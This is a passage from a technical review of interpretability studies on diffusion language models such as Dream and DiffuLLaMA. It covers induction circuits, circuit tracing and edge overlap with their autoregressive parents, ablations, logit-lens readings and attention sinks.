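Catruna and Radoi checked this in the weights. Without LayerNorm, the residual vector at each position is a sum of parts: the token embedding, the position embedding and the output of each first-layer head. If $c_i^a$ is part $a$ at the blank $i$ and $c_j^b$ is part $b$ at the source $j$, the attention logit between them is, up to a scaling constant,

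$$\sum_{a,b}(c_i^a)^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,c_j^b.$$

Each term gives the contribution of one pair of parts. In every selected induction head, the largest term was the one in which the same first-layer head supplied both the query and the key. That term contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 logits, while every other term contributed less than 2.4.

When a sequence contains a source A B C and a blank between another A and C, the previous-token head labels both the source B and the blank "comes after A", and the next-token head labels both "comes before C". Some induction heads match the first label and others match the second. Both groups attend to B and copy its identity into the blank. The procedure does not depend on whether the source is to the left or right of the blank.

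The copying step is less exact than the matching step. In one representative head, attending to a token tended to raise that token's logit, but it raised that logit more than any other in the full vocabulary for only about one in five source tokens. Several heads have to add their outputs, which may be one reason the scores stay well below perfect copying.

If the blank's false match with itself were at full strength, the source would get at most half of a head's attention. In two of the three-layer models, every selected induction head gave the source more than half on average, so those heads must have some way of favouring the source over the blank. Most heads in the two-layer models gave it less than half, so the false match may still affect them.

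### Sources that compete

The two labels can also point to different answers. Catruna and Radoi built prompts in which one source matched the blank's left neighbour and another matched its right neighbour:

```
left match       right match      blank
X   A   Q  ...   J   B   Y   ...  X   ____   Y
```

The models gave A and B nearly equal probabilities. The log probability of A minus that of B ranged from -0.01 to 0.32 across the six models, so A was at most about 1.4 times as likely as B. When both sources supported A, the difference was between 2.1 and 2.8. Removing the previous-token head moved the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head moved it towards A. Each pathway can therefore shift the prediction by itself, which the ablation drops alone could not establish.

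### How much context the circuit needs

The circuit uses slightly more context than the two tokens next to the blank. When none of the blank's neighbours matched the source's, the score was 0.03. It rose to 2.28 with one matching neighbour on each side and to 4.29 with two on each side, and longer matches added almost nothing.

Weaker first-layer heads, which attend two places to the left or right, account for the wider window. Removing one of them raised the loss by 0.4 to 0.7 nats. Elhage and colleagues had noticed heads that attend slightly further back than the previous token in some of their autoregressive models. The heads that attend two places to the right are especially relevant to Dream, whose output shift requires such heads.

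Heavy masking did little harm as long as nearby tokens stayed visible. With two neighbours left unmasked on each side, the two-layer score rose from 4.31 to 4.71 as masking increased to 90 percent. The score fell to about 0.5 when the nearby tokens were masked instead.

The models also represent the fraction of the whole text that is masked, although they receive no explicit signal for it. A linear probe can recover this fraction from a single position after the first attention layer. Copying this information from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one made the model's predictions less certain, so the model uses it as an implicit timestep.

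### What to look for in Dream

In these experiments, the clearest sign of a rebuilt circuit is a next-token head in an early layer, because a causal parent cannot have one. Such heads also occur in BERT, an older but larger model with MLPs that learned to fill in masked words with two-way attention. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports five heads that put more than half of their attention on the next token and four that do the same for the previous token, mostly in early layers. This makes it reasonable to expect next-token heads in Dream, though it does not show that BERT uses them for induction.

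Jeon and Ham (2026), in *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models*, found that some heads in LLaDA-8B mostly attend to nearby tokens and others to distant ones, with similar trends in Dream-7B. But they measured the absolute distance between two positions, so a previous-token head and a next-token head would get the same value. A search for this circuit has to distinguish between the two.

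Reverse copying is a weaker signature, because an inherited circuit might also produce it when the blank's left neighbour is visible. A test that leaves only the right neighbour visible would be more informative. Conflict prompts could also help. A strong preference for the source that matches on the left would suggest that the inherited pathway still dominates, while a near tie would suggest that the descendant has a working pathway on each side.

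Even a complete two-way circuit in Dream would not prove that conversion had discarded the original circuit. The previous-token head does the same job in both circuits, so the converted model could keep the original head and add a next-token head. It could also keep the whole original circuit for masked positions with a visible left neighbour and use new heads for the rest. Only ablations could distinguish these possibilities.

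The small models have other limits as a guide to Dream. MLPs might take over part of the matching or copying, and Catruna and Radoi leave open whether the same circuit supports in-context learning in natural language. They studied only diffusion with a mask symbol, and their models lack the output shift that may let Dream keep more of its parent's circuit.

Most importantly, every model in the study started from random weights. If a model can already copy from the left, learning a second way to copy would improve its predictions less, so training might produce a different circuit even with the same data and objective. Converting one of the small autoregressive models would test this directly. Kong and colleagues' comparisons of full-size models do include diffusion models that started with an autoregressive circuit.

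## Circuit tracing: Dream and DiffuLLaMA against their parents

To look for inherited circuits in full-size models, Kong and colleagues traced which internal connections Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B use on a task, did the same for their diffusion descendants, Dream-7B and DiffuLLaMA, and counted the connections each pair shares. They conclude that conversion keeps the parent's circuits for tasks that depend on the text to the left, but reorganizes the computation for tasks that need the whole text at once. The claim that circuits are kept holds partly, and in a different way for each pair. The evidence for reorganization comes from comparisons in which the effect of the task is hard to separate from the effect of how the two kinds of model generate text.

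### The four tasks

The study uses two tasks of each sort. The examples here are illustrations.

| Task | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification (the name task) | When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to ____ | Give the name that appears only once |
| Greater-Than | The war lasted from 1732 to 17____ | Give a number above 32 |
| Countdown | Make 22 from 3, 5 and 7 | Write an equation, such as 3 × 5 + 7 = 22 |
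| Semantic infilling | She took an umbrella, ____, and arrived dry | Write words that fit both sides |

For each task, Kong and colleagues used 500 items that both the parent and the descendant solve. This avoids comparing a working circuit with a failing one, but it also excludes the items that only one model solves, which are the ones where conversion changed the result.

In the name task, the blank comes after the whole prompt, and the diffusion model fills it in a single denoising step. With the output shift, Dream makes this prediction at the last visible word, as Qwen2.5 does, so the parent's circuit could do the whole task. A Countdown answer takes 12 tokens in the Qwen pair and 13 in the LLaMA pair. The diffusion model uses one denoising step per token, and the traced circuit is an average over those steps.

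To check which tasks depend on text to the right, the team measured Dream's uncertainty about a token with only the text to its left, and again with the text on both sides. The reduction in uncertainty is positive if the text on the right helps. It was +0.42 for Countdown and +0.60 for infilling, but -0.80 for Greater-Than. For the name task, the 95 percent interval was -0.92 to -0.58.

The negative values are odd. On average, extra context cannot make a token harder to predict for a model that uses it properly, so useless right-hand context should give a difference of zero. Dream became less certain with more context, so the values reflect Dream's behavior as much as the tasks. The ordering of the four tasks still looks sensible.

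### How the tracing works

The method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the token embeddings, the attention heads, the MLPs and the logits. An edge runs from each component to every later component that can read its output from the residual stream. Each head's query, key and value inputs have their own edges.

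Suppose one wants to know whether a certain edge matters for "Mary". The direct test, activation patching, takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record how far the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, for instance one in which the second "John" is a third name, so that "Mary" is no longer the obvious answer.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but let the receiving component read what the sending component wrote on the corrupted prompt. Everything else stays clean.
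4. Take the change in the logit difference as the edge's score.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) put the computation at two passes through the network for every edge on every prompt. LLaMA-2-7B has about 1.59 million edges, so 500 prompts would take roughly 1.6 billion passes.

EAP-IG estimates all the scores at once with gradients. If $z_u$ is the output of the sending component $u$, $r_v$ is the input that $v$ reads, and $L$ is the logit difference, the estimate is

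$$S(u\to v)\approx\big(z_u^{\text{corr}}-z_u\big)^{\top}\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_v}\bigg|_{x_{\text{corr}}+\frac km(x-x_{\text{corr}})}$$

The first factor is how much the sender's output changes between the two prompts. The second is how sensitive the answer is to that input, averaged over $m$ blends of the corrupted embeddings $x_{\text{corr}}$ and the clean ones $x$.

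The averaging matters because networks saturate. In a toy case, the answer depends on an edge through a sigmoid, and the edge carries 8 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing the clean value with the corrupted one lowers the answer by 0.50. The sigmoid is almost flat at the clean end, so the gradient there gives an estimated drop of only 0.003. Averaging the gradient over five blends raises the estimate to 0.30, which is still too low but large enough to mark the edge as important. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, five blends worked better than two.

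For each model and task, Kong and colleagues ranked the edges by this score and kept the top 1,000. They report a faithfulness of 0.6 for circuits of this size, so a good part of the model's behaviour lies outside the circuit. With 800 edges, the graph no longer connected the input to the output. They also scored each component by summing the scores of its edges in the circuit, and kept the 100 highest-scoring components, which account for more than 65 percent of the total.

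*Have Faith in Faithfulness* notes that simply taking the top edges often selects components with no incoming or no outgoing edges in the circuit. It proposes a search that adds only edges that connect to the circuit found so far.

### Overlap and depth

The main measure is edge overlap, the Jaccard index $J$ of the two sets of 1,000 edges. The number of shared edges, $s$, is easier to picture. Since the union has $2000-s$ edges, $s=2000J/(1+J)$. The same method works for the top 100 components. The appendix also lists each model's 30 strongest edges, so readers can count how many a parent and its descendant share.

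| Task and pair | Edge overlap | Shared edges of 1,000 | Shared edges of the top 30 | Shared components of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task, Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.193 | 324 | 3 | 19 |
| Name task, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 162 | 20 | 22 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 and Dream | 0.008 | 16 | 12 | 17 |
| Countdown, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 62 | 3 | 15 |

The claim that conversion preserves the name circuit and abandons the Countdown circuit is based on the edge overlaps. The name task has twenty times as many shared edges as Countdown in the Qwen pair, but less than three times as many in the LLaMA pair.

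Depth is the other measure. It is the average layer number of the circuit, with each layer $l$ weighted by the total score $A_l$ of its components:

$$\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Name task | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Countdown | 16.6 | 4.9 |

On Countdown, Dream's circuit sits almost twelve layers earlier than its parent's. For infilling, Dream's depth is 3.8 in the main results. Kong and colleagues call this front-loading, meaning that the diffusion model does more of its computation in its first layers. On the name task, Dream's circuit sits about three layers later than its parent's, a modest shift but not what one would expect if conversion had left the circuit unchanged.

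The study also reports relative depths, but it calculates them by dividing by 32, the number of layers in LLaMA-2-7B. Qwen2.5-7B and Dream have 28, so Dream's name circuit lies about 73 percent of the way up the network, not 64 percent. The correction does not affect the comparison between parent and descendant.

An average depth can also hide where the computation is. Among Dream's 30 strongest Countdown edges, 14 lie entirely within the embeddings and the first two layers, and the other 16 start and end in layer 21 or later. The average of 4.9 comes from scores heavily concentrated at the bottom of the network and a second cluster at the top that resembles the parent's, so it doesn't show that Dream solves Countdown around layer 5.

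### How much overlap to expect

Two circuits of this size would share almost no edges by chance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The same rule gives 1.59 million for LLaMA-2-7B and about 0.94 million for Qwen2.5-7B, if every head has its own key and value edges. Two random sets of 1,000 edges would share about 0.6 on average in the LLaMA models and 1.1 in the Qwen models. Even the 16 edges shared on Countdown are about fifteen times the chance level.

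There are far fewer components, so chance accounts for more of the overlap. Qwen2.5-7B has 812 heads and MLPs, and LLaMA-2-7B has 1,056. Two random sets of 100 would share about 12 components in Qwen and 9 in LLaMA. The observed overlaps of 15 to 22 are somewhat higher and hardly depend on the task. The Qwen pair shares 19 top components on the name task and 17 on Countdown. If conversion had preserved one circuit and replaced the other, the difference between tasks should be large.

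Chance is a low bar, because no one would expect a descendant to share nothing with its parent. A more useful baseline is the overlap between two tracings of the same model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applied two methods, EAP-IG and ACDC, to the same models and the same task. The two circuits overlapped by 0.60 in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.28 in one with 1.4 billion, and the overlap showed a clear downward trend as models grew. The overlap of 0.193 between Qwen2.5 and Dream is lower than both figures, although if the trend continues, two tracings of a single 7B model might not agree much better. However, the earlier figures compare different methods, whereas Kong and colleagues used the same method on both models, which should raise the agreement.

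Changing the data alone can also alter a circuit. Méloux and colleagues randomly redrew the prompts 100 times and repeated the tracing each time, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on tasks that included the name task and Greater-Than. They also varied the corruption and the scoring. The resulting circuits differed greatly. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that different sentence templates for one task activate distinct circuits, and proposes a scoring method, CEAP, whose circuits are usually more stable than those of EAP-IG. *Explanation Multiplicity* finds that circuits found with different reasonable settings are still more stable than random ones of the same size, so the method does detect real structure.

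The study's only within-model figure is that the selected components overlapped by more than 70 percent across a diffusion model's denoising steps. Parent and descendant share only 15 to 22 of their top 100, so unstable scoring probably can't explain the whole difference. However, the denoising steps use the same items, which removes one of the main sources of noise. Tracing Qwen2.5-7B twice, with freshly drawn prompts each time, would show how close 324 shared edges is to a perfect match. If the two tracings shared 400 edges, Dream would have inherited nearly everything the method can detect, whereas 900 would mean it had lost most of it.

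The measured overlap also depends on the corruption. When Kong and colleagues used a harder corruption for the name task, the overlap doubled to 0.390, or 561 shared edges. The models had not changed, so the extra 237 edges came only from contrasting the clean prompts with different corrupted ones. An absolute statement such as "a third of the circuit survives" is therefore not very informative. A shift of this size could not close the gap between 324 and 16, but the gap between 162 and 62 is too small to support much of a conclusion.

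### What the strongest edges show

The lists of the 30 strongest edges show what kind of circuit each model uses. In the study's notation, a28.h7 is head 7 in layer 28 and m4 is the MLP in layer 4, with layers counted from zero.

In the LLaMA pair, 20 of the 30 strongest name-task edges are identical. Most of these are early in the circuit and connect the embeddings, the first few MLPs and a head in layer 3, a3.h26. The differences are mostly late in the circuit. Of the ten edges found only in LLaMA-2's list, eight run from a late component directly to the logits. DiffuLLaMA's list instead has a strong edge from a28.h7 to the logits. That head takes part of its value input from a18.h9 and a27.h29, which both write directly to the logits in LLaMA-2, and a27.h29 still does so in DiffuLLaMA. Conversion seems to have kept the beginning of this circuit and rerouted part of the end.

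The Qwen pair looks very different. In Qwen2.5, 21 of the 30 strongest edges go directly to the logits, most of them from heads in the last few layers. Dream has five such edges. Nineteen of Dream's 30 connect one MLP to another, compared with one of Qwen2.5's. The two models share three edges, all of which go to the logits, from a24.h24, a25.h24 and m25.

Dream inherited more of its parent's name circuit than DiffuLLaMA did when the top 1,000 edges are counted, but DiffuLLaMA inherited far more when only the top 30 are. This could happen if DiffuLLaMA kept the strongest edges and lost the weaker ones, while Dream kept many edges of middling importance and changed the most important ones. The strongest edges seem the better guide to whether a mechanism is inherited, since a circuit can lose many weak edges and still work the same way.

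The Countdown lists are harder to reconcile with the overlaps. Qwen2.5 and Dream share 12 of their 30 strongest edges on this task, almost all near the output. An overlap of 0.008 would mean they share only four of the remaining edges. It would be strange, though arithmetically possible, for agreement to be 40 percent at the top of the ranking and practically zero just below it. Perhaps the study computed the overlap separately for each item or step and then averaged the results, but built the lists from scores that were already averaged. Either way, the part of Dream that produces the Countdown answer has more in common with its parent than the phrase "abandoned pathways" suggests.

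DiffuLLaMA's strongest edges on Countdown are consistent with a large reorganization. Of the top 30, 27 start from the embeddings or the MLP in layer 1, and only one ends above layer 6. LLaMA-2's strongest edges include many between MLPs in layers 6 to 15.

### An edge that may belong to an induction circuit

One of the 20 edges common to LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA runs from a5.h15 to the key input of a6.h30. It ranks 13th in LLaMA-2's list and 12th in DiffuLLaMA's.

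An induction circuit needs such a connection, usually called key composition, from a previous-token head to the key of an induction head. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) distinguishes it from query composition, where an earlier head finds a duplicate of the current token and passes on its position, which the later head reads through its query. In a replication published with the paper of Olsson and colleagues, key composition dominated the matching in two-layer models. The previous-token head did little besides attend to the token before, since replacing its attention with an exact "look one back" pattern recovered 99 percent of the loss that removing the head would cause.

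GPT-2 small's circuit for the name task has an edge of the same form. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes it as a connection from previous-token head 4.11 to the key of induction head 5.5. These two heads are also in adjacent layers, early enough for later heads to use the result.

Other entries in the lists support the same interpretation. Both LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA have a strong edge from m4 to the *query* of a6.h30. This would fit an induction head, whose query has to describe the current token, since an early MLP can supply that description. LLaMA-2's Countdown list also contains an edge from a5.h15 to the key of a different head, a7.h6, as one would expect of a previous-token head, which often serves several induction heads. And a5.h15 barely favours any output token directly, as one would expect of a head that only passes information to other heads. The token it promotes most receives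 a probability of about 0.00004, compared with 0.00003 for an even spread over LLaMA's 32,000 tokens.

Independent confirmation is harder to find. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) lists the heads that LLaMA-2-7B uses for a puzzle in which every sum is off by one. The seven previous-token heads it lists are all in layers 27 to 30, and neither a5.h15 nor a6.h30 appears anywhere in the list. But the list includes only heads that passed an importance threshold for that puzzle, so it doesn't show what the others do.

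A direct test would be cheap. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, give each head two scores, and LLaMA-2-7B is among the models they study. With $A_{t,t'}$ as the attention from position $t$ to position $t'$ in a sequence of $T$ tokens, the previous-token score is

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}A_{t,t-1}$$

averaged over sequences of random tokens. The induction score is the average of $A_{t,\,t-L+1}$ over the second copy of a repeated segment, where $L$ is the distance between the copies and $t-L+1$ is the position of the token to be copied. If a5.h15 scores near 1 on the first measure and a6.h30 scores high on the second, they are the pair they appear to be. Neither score requires masks or text generation, so one could compute them for DiffuLLaMA in exactly the same way.

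If they passed in both models, an induction connection would have survived conversion. The theoretical argument predicts this for a model that keeps the output shift, because the word to the left of the blank is always visible in the name task.

The name task is a limited test of induction, though. Kong and colleagues say autoregressive models solve it mainly with induction heads, but in GPT-2 small, where the circuit is best known, these heads play a supporting role. They help to detect that "John" has already occurred, other heads use this to steer attention away from John, and a third set copies the remaining name. An overlap score for the whole circuit combines all these parts, so a descendant could score well after losing its induction heads or badly while keeping them.

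### Ablations

A shared edge might contribute little in the descendant, so Kong and colleagues also removed edges. Accuracy on the name task was 28.1 percent after they removed the edges shared by parent and descendant, compared with 92.4 percent after they removed random edges that the two don't share. The descendant clearly relies heavily on the shared edges, which is the best evidence in the study that conversion preserves something functional.

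A better control than random edges would be new edges with equally high scores. The shared edges were all chosen from the top 1,000 in both models, while a random edge is usually weak, so removing shared edges should do more damage whether or not inheritance matters. If removing the high-scoring new edges also ruined accuracy, the circuit would be partly inherited and partly rebuilt, with both parts necessary. The strongest edges in Dream's list suggest that this is plausible.

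Kong and colleagues tested front-loading on Countdown by zeroing the outputs of the highest-ranked heads and MLP dimensions in layers 2 to 8. The diffusion model's accuracy fell from 91.2 to 35.2 percent. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions, or components in layers 16 to 24, left it at 89.4 percent. They consider this unambiguous evidence that the early layers do the planning the task requires.

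The ablation result is weaker evidence than it seems, mainly because the same test was not run on the parent. Early layers matter in any transformer because all later layers build on their output. Zeroing the most active components in layers 2 to 8 of Qwen2.5 might well do as much damage, in which case the result would not be evidence about conversion.

For Dream at least, the ablation and its late control also both miss the components that ranked as most important in the tracing. None of Dream's 30 strongest Countdown edges starts or ends in layers 2 to 8, and its early edges are all in layers 0 and 1, which the ablation spared. The late control stops at layer 24, but the first three edges in Dream's list run to the logits from the MLPs in layers 25, 26 and 27.

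The accuracy of 91.2 percent before ablation matches neither the 47.7 percent on the full Countdown set nor the nearly 100 percent expected on items chosen because both models solve them. Without knowing which items were tested, we can't tell how far the drop to 35.2 percent would apply to the items used for tracing.

### Are the components less specialized?

The study also uses the logit lens to interpret the outputs of the important components. This method multiplies a component's output by the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into token scores, giving a list of the tokens that the component pushes towards, as if it were the last part of the network.

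For the name task, Kong and colleagues report medians over the top 100 components, apart from the share of names:

| Model | Components whose top token is a name | Advantage of names | Gap between the top two logits | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 0.90 | 2.12 | 0.97 |
| Dream-7B | 19.7% | 0.31 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 13.4% | 0.89 | 0.70 | 1.81 |
| DiffuLLaMA | 25.2% | 0.05 | 0.49 | 2.01 |

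The advantage of names compares, on a logarithmic scale, the weight of names among a component's top tokens with the weight of the other top tokens. In both parents, a name gets about 2.5 times the weight of a non-name. In Dream the factor is 1.4, and in DiffuLLaMA the weights are nearly equal. Higher entropy means a component spreads its support more evenly over its top tokens.

More components have a name as their top token in the diffusion models than in their parents, but each promotes names less strongly. Kong and colleagues conclude that a few specialized heads determine the answer in the parents, while many components contribute to it in the diffusion models. Copying heads would then be partly inherited, still contributing to the answer but no longer dominating it.

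Some heads in the LLaMA pair fit this description well. In both models, the tokens that a23.h20 promotes most are "Sarah" and "Vir", but the probability of "Sarah" is about 0.004 in LLaMA-2 and 0.0004 in DiffuLLaMA. Another head, a26.h21, promotes "Marian" most in both models. These heads appear to serve the same function after conversion, though the effect of at least the first is weaker.

In Qwen2.5, several heads in the last layer assign high probability to names under the lens, including a27.h17, which gives "Christina" 0.44. Dream's a24.h24 has the strongest edge in the whole name circuit, yet its top token gets a probability of only 0.000008. An even spread over the vocabulary of about 152,000 would give 0.0000066, so the lens shows practically no preference in this head. The head may work through other heads and MLPs. The lens may also have been applied at the wrong position, since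 the output shift means that a reading at the blank itself would miss the answer. The study reports that it read the diffusion models at a fixed set of positions, and it would be worth checking whether these allow for the shift.

The name share should be low on a task without names, but on Greater-Than, which is about years, names make up 14.5 percent of the top ten tokens in Dream's components, 13.2 percent in LLaMA-2's and 6.4 percent in Qwen2.5's. Both parents score about the same on the name task. The comparison is inexact because the name task's measure counts only the top token, but much of the name share in the averages seems to be background that appears regardless of the task. DiffuLLaMA is the exception, with 25.2 percent on the name task and 12.1 percent on Greater-Than.

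On Greater-Than and infilling, the contrast in sharpness comes almost entirely from Qwen2.5. Its average gap between the top two logits is about 3.1 on both tasks, compared with less than 0.11 in each of the other three models. LLaMA-2 is also autoregressive, but its entropy of 2.26 is already close to 2.30, the maximum for ten tokens, so it has very little specialization to lose. On infilling, DiffuLLaMA's components are slightly sharper than LLaMA-2's by entropy, 2.263 against 2.267. The safest reading is that Dream's components look far less specialized than Qwen2.5's under this lens, while in the LLaMA pair the effect appears mainly on the name task.

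Finally, the team labelled what individual "neurons" (single coordinates of the residual stream) in layers 0 to 4 respond to. For each neuron, they collected the tokens that activate it most and generated a description automatically. On the name task, 2,821 of LLaMA-2's neurons had the label "descriptive adjectives", while DiffuLLaMA's largest group had 193 neurons. On Countdown, LLaMA-2 had 1,012 neurons for numerical values, while DiffuLLaMA's largest group had 207.

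The descendant's early layers look less tuned to the task in these counts. But the largest group of neurons in DiffuLLaMA on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, is labeled "synonyms for happiness or joy", so either these neurons have nothing to do with the task or the labels are unreliable. Either way, the labels don't help explain how the model plans an equation. A previous-token head could also work well regardless of what the neurons around it respond to.

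### Preserved on prefix tasks, reorganized on global ones?

The study's main conclusion depends on comparing tasks that differ in more than their need for context on the right. The name task has one blank and one denoising step, while Countdown has 12 or 13 of each. Parent and descendant also receive exactly the same text before they answer in the name task, but usually not in Countdown. There, the parent receives the equation up to the current token, while the diffusion model receives a partly filled row of blanks that changes from step to step. Even a single unchanged model uses different connections for different inputs, so some of the drop in overlap would occur without any rewiring.

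Tracing Dream while it fills in the Countdown answer strictly from left to right could separate the two explanations, because its visible text would then match its parent's at every step, apart from the remaining blanks. If the overlap stayed at 0.008, conversion would have replaced the circuit, but if it rose towards the level of the name task, the order of generation would account for much of the difference. Another good control would be a long answer that depends only on the text to its left, such as the second copy of a repeated passage. This would also test induction more directly than any of the four tasks.

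The depth results are sensitive to the same choices. Dream's depth on infilling is 3.8 in the main results but about 10.6 in a test that varied the number of denoising steps. The first value makes infilling look like Countdown, while the second is more than a third of the way up the network and makes the front-loading weaker. A difference of about seven layers suggests that either the depth measure is unreliable or the number of steps has a large effect on it, in which case tasks have to be compared at the same number of steps.

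By the definitions used here, Dream's name circuit is better described as partly rebuilt than as preserved. It shares 324 edges with the parent's circuit, and those edges matter to the result, but its strongest edges run mainly between MLPs, it lies three layers deeper, and its components are no longer selective for particular names. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this loss of selectivity and describe it as a redistribution of roles within a similar overall layout. DiffuLLaMA is the more convincing case of inheritance, although its edge overlap is smaller.

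The difference between the pairs might reflect Dream's much longer training, which allowed more time for the circuits inherited from its parent to be replaced. But the pairs also differ in their parent models, training data and loss weights. Neither pair has a control model that received the same amount of further training with the original objective, so some of the rewiring in Dream might have happened without the change to diffusion.

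An earlier version of the paper said in its abstract that diffusion training "fundamentally reorganizes internal computation to support non-sequential global planning". The latest abstract makes a weaker claim, which fits the evidence. For the name task, the tracing shows that parts of the parent's circuit survive and that accuracy depends on them. For Countdown, it shows that the diffusion models rely on different edges, many of them very early, though the conditions also differ from the parent's. For induction heads, it found one promising edge in the LLaMA pair and nothing comparable among Dream's strongest connections.

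## Measurements of attention and hidden states

Circuit tracing needs a task, a corrupted version of each prompt and a cutoff for which edges to keep, and its results depend on all three. Attention weights and hidden states are simpler to record, because the model only has to run on a text. Several groups have recorded them in Dream-7B, and they disagree about how much of an autoregressive model remains in it. Dream's attention looks unlike that of autoregressive models by most measures, but its hidden states look almost the same as Qwen2.5-7B's by a common measure. Both results can be true, because neither kind of measurement tracks an individual copying head from Qwen2.5-7B to Dream.

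### Attention sinks

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head has to attend somewhere even when the text contains nothing it can use. Induction heads are in this situation most of the time, since most tokens do not continue a repeated passage. In autoregressive models, many heads put their spare attention on the first token, which every later position can attend to. A token that attracts a large share of attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink.

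A sink can absorb most of a copying head's attention when nothing matches. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 ordinary tokens with logit 0 and a sink with logit 6. With no match, the sink receives $403/503\approx0.80$ of the attention. If a true match with logit 8 appears, the match receives 0.86 and the sink only 0.12. Without the sink, a head with no match would spread its attention evenly over the 100 tokens and write their average into the residual stream.

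Attention to a sink keeps a head's output small only if the sink's value vector, which holds the content the head collects from that token, is short. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured the value vectors of 10,000 sinks and 10,000 ordinary tokens in each model. Their average length in Dream was 3.15 for sinks and 7.79 for other tokens, and in LLaDA it was 2.36 and 7.60. A head's output can be no longer than the average length of the value vectors, weighted by attention. If a head in Dream puts 90 percent of its attention on a typical sink and the rest on ordinary tokens, that limit is about 3.6, less than half of what it would be without the sink.

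In an autoregressive model, the first token is special because it is the only one that every position can attend to. After conversion, attention runs both ways and every position can attend to every other, so any token could be the attention sink. Checking whether Dream still uses its parent model's sink is therefore a simple test of inheritance, though it only tests what copying heads do when they are not copying.

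### Dream's sinks depend on position

Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, looked for sinks in Dream-7B, LLaDA-8B and MMaDA-8B, a multimodal model trained from LLaDA. For each head and denoising step, they calculated the average attention that token $j$ receives from all $S$ positions,

$$\bar A_j=\frac1S\sum_{i=1}^{S}A_{ij},$$

and called $j$ a sink if this value exceeded the average for the other tokens by more than a threshold $\epsilon$. They set $\epsilon=3$, which cannot be on the scale of the formula, because an average of attention weights never exceeds 1. If they added up the incoming attention without dividing by $S$, the average token would score 1 and a sink would need about 4, which is a sensible threshold. On whatever scale they used, it excluded at least 96 percent of tokens.

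All three models had attention sinks, and in Dream and LLaDA the sinks moved during generation. In Dream they often started at the rightmost masked token and shifted left as the model filled in the text, whatever the tokens were. This happened mostly in the early layers. LLaDA's sinks formed on punctuation, whitespace and end-of-sequence tokens, and tended to move right. In some of its deepest layers, masked and visible positions had separate sinks.

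Rulli and colleagues attribute the difference to Dream's origin, suggesting that the representations it inherited from Qwen2.5 are less suited to two-way attention, so it relies on position instead of content. They did not measure Qwen2.5, so this is a conjecture. Dream may have inherited a reliance on position, but it could not have inherited its sink at the last token, because Qwen2.5 uses causal attention, under which no other position can attend to that token.

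The samplers could explain part of the contrast. LLaDA generated text in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, so a sink connected with the current block would move to the right. Dream could fill any position at any step, so its rightmost mask would move to the left if it filled the end of the text early. Running both models with the same generation order would show whether the two directions depend on how the models were trained.

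The contrast between Dream and LLaDA is also less sharp because the mask symbol was a common sink in both, accounting for 32 percent of sinks in Dream and 37 percent in LLaDA. A whitespace token made up another 37 percent in LLaDA but only 9 percent in Dream. The five most frequent sink tokens covered 80 percent of cases in LLaDA and 54 percent in Dream, so Dream's sinks do fall on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if position matters more there.

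Mask tokens often act as attention sinks, which affects the false match between a copying head and the blank being filled. Masks clearly do not repel attention in general, so a fix through the mask embedding would have to act on the particular directions that induction heads read. If masks have short value vectors like other sinks, a head that attends to the blank by mistake copies little from it, although the true source still loses attention.

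### Weaker anchors in both models

*Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared attention in diffusion and autoregressive models. Dai and colleagues averaged the attention over all heads in a layer, found the tokens that stood out, and added up their share of attention. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token alone received a very large share in most layers. In LLaDA and Dream, the prominent tokens received a much smaller share. These tokens, which the paper calls floating tokens, were spread over several positions and moved between layers and denoising steps.

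Causal attention favours the first token in this measure even without a sink, because more positions can attend to it, but the effect is small. In a 1,000-token text with evenly spread causal attention, the first token would receive about 0.75 percent of the total. The strong concentration in Llama and Qwen must therefore be learned, and its weakening in Dream is a real change.

The two studies agree on whether sinks move, but they make different comparisons. Rulli and colleagues compare Dream with LLaDA and see a trace of Dream's parent, Qwen2.5. Dai and colleagues compare both with autoregressive models and see a departure from the parent. Dream could have moved far from Qwen2.5 and still depend more on position than LLaDA does. Averaging over heads would hide this difference between Dream and LLaDA if only some heads showed it.

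Their counts of sink tokens do conflict. Dai and colleagues report that 61 percent of floating tokens were line breaks, 29 percent were end-of-text markers, and only 2 percent were masks. Their list uses LLaDA's name for the mask symbol, so it presumably describes LLaDA, for which Rulli and colleagues found that 37 percent were masks. Different prompts may explain some of this gap, and so may averaging over a whole layer, which can hide a mask that is a sink for only a few heads. The list does not establish whether Dream's sinks follow position.

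Dai and colleagues also traced attention through the whole network while the model answered a question from ten documents, one of which contained the answer. They averaged each layer's attention matrix with an identity matrix, which represents the residual stream, and multiplied the resulting matrices across all layers. The product estimates how much each part of the input influences every other part. When they moved the relevant document from first to fifth to tenth place, the strongest influence moved with it in Dream but stayed at the first token in Qwen.

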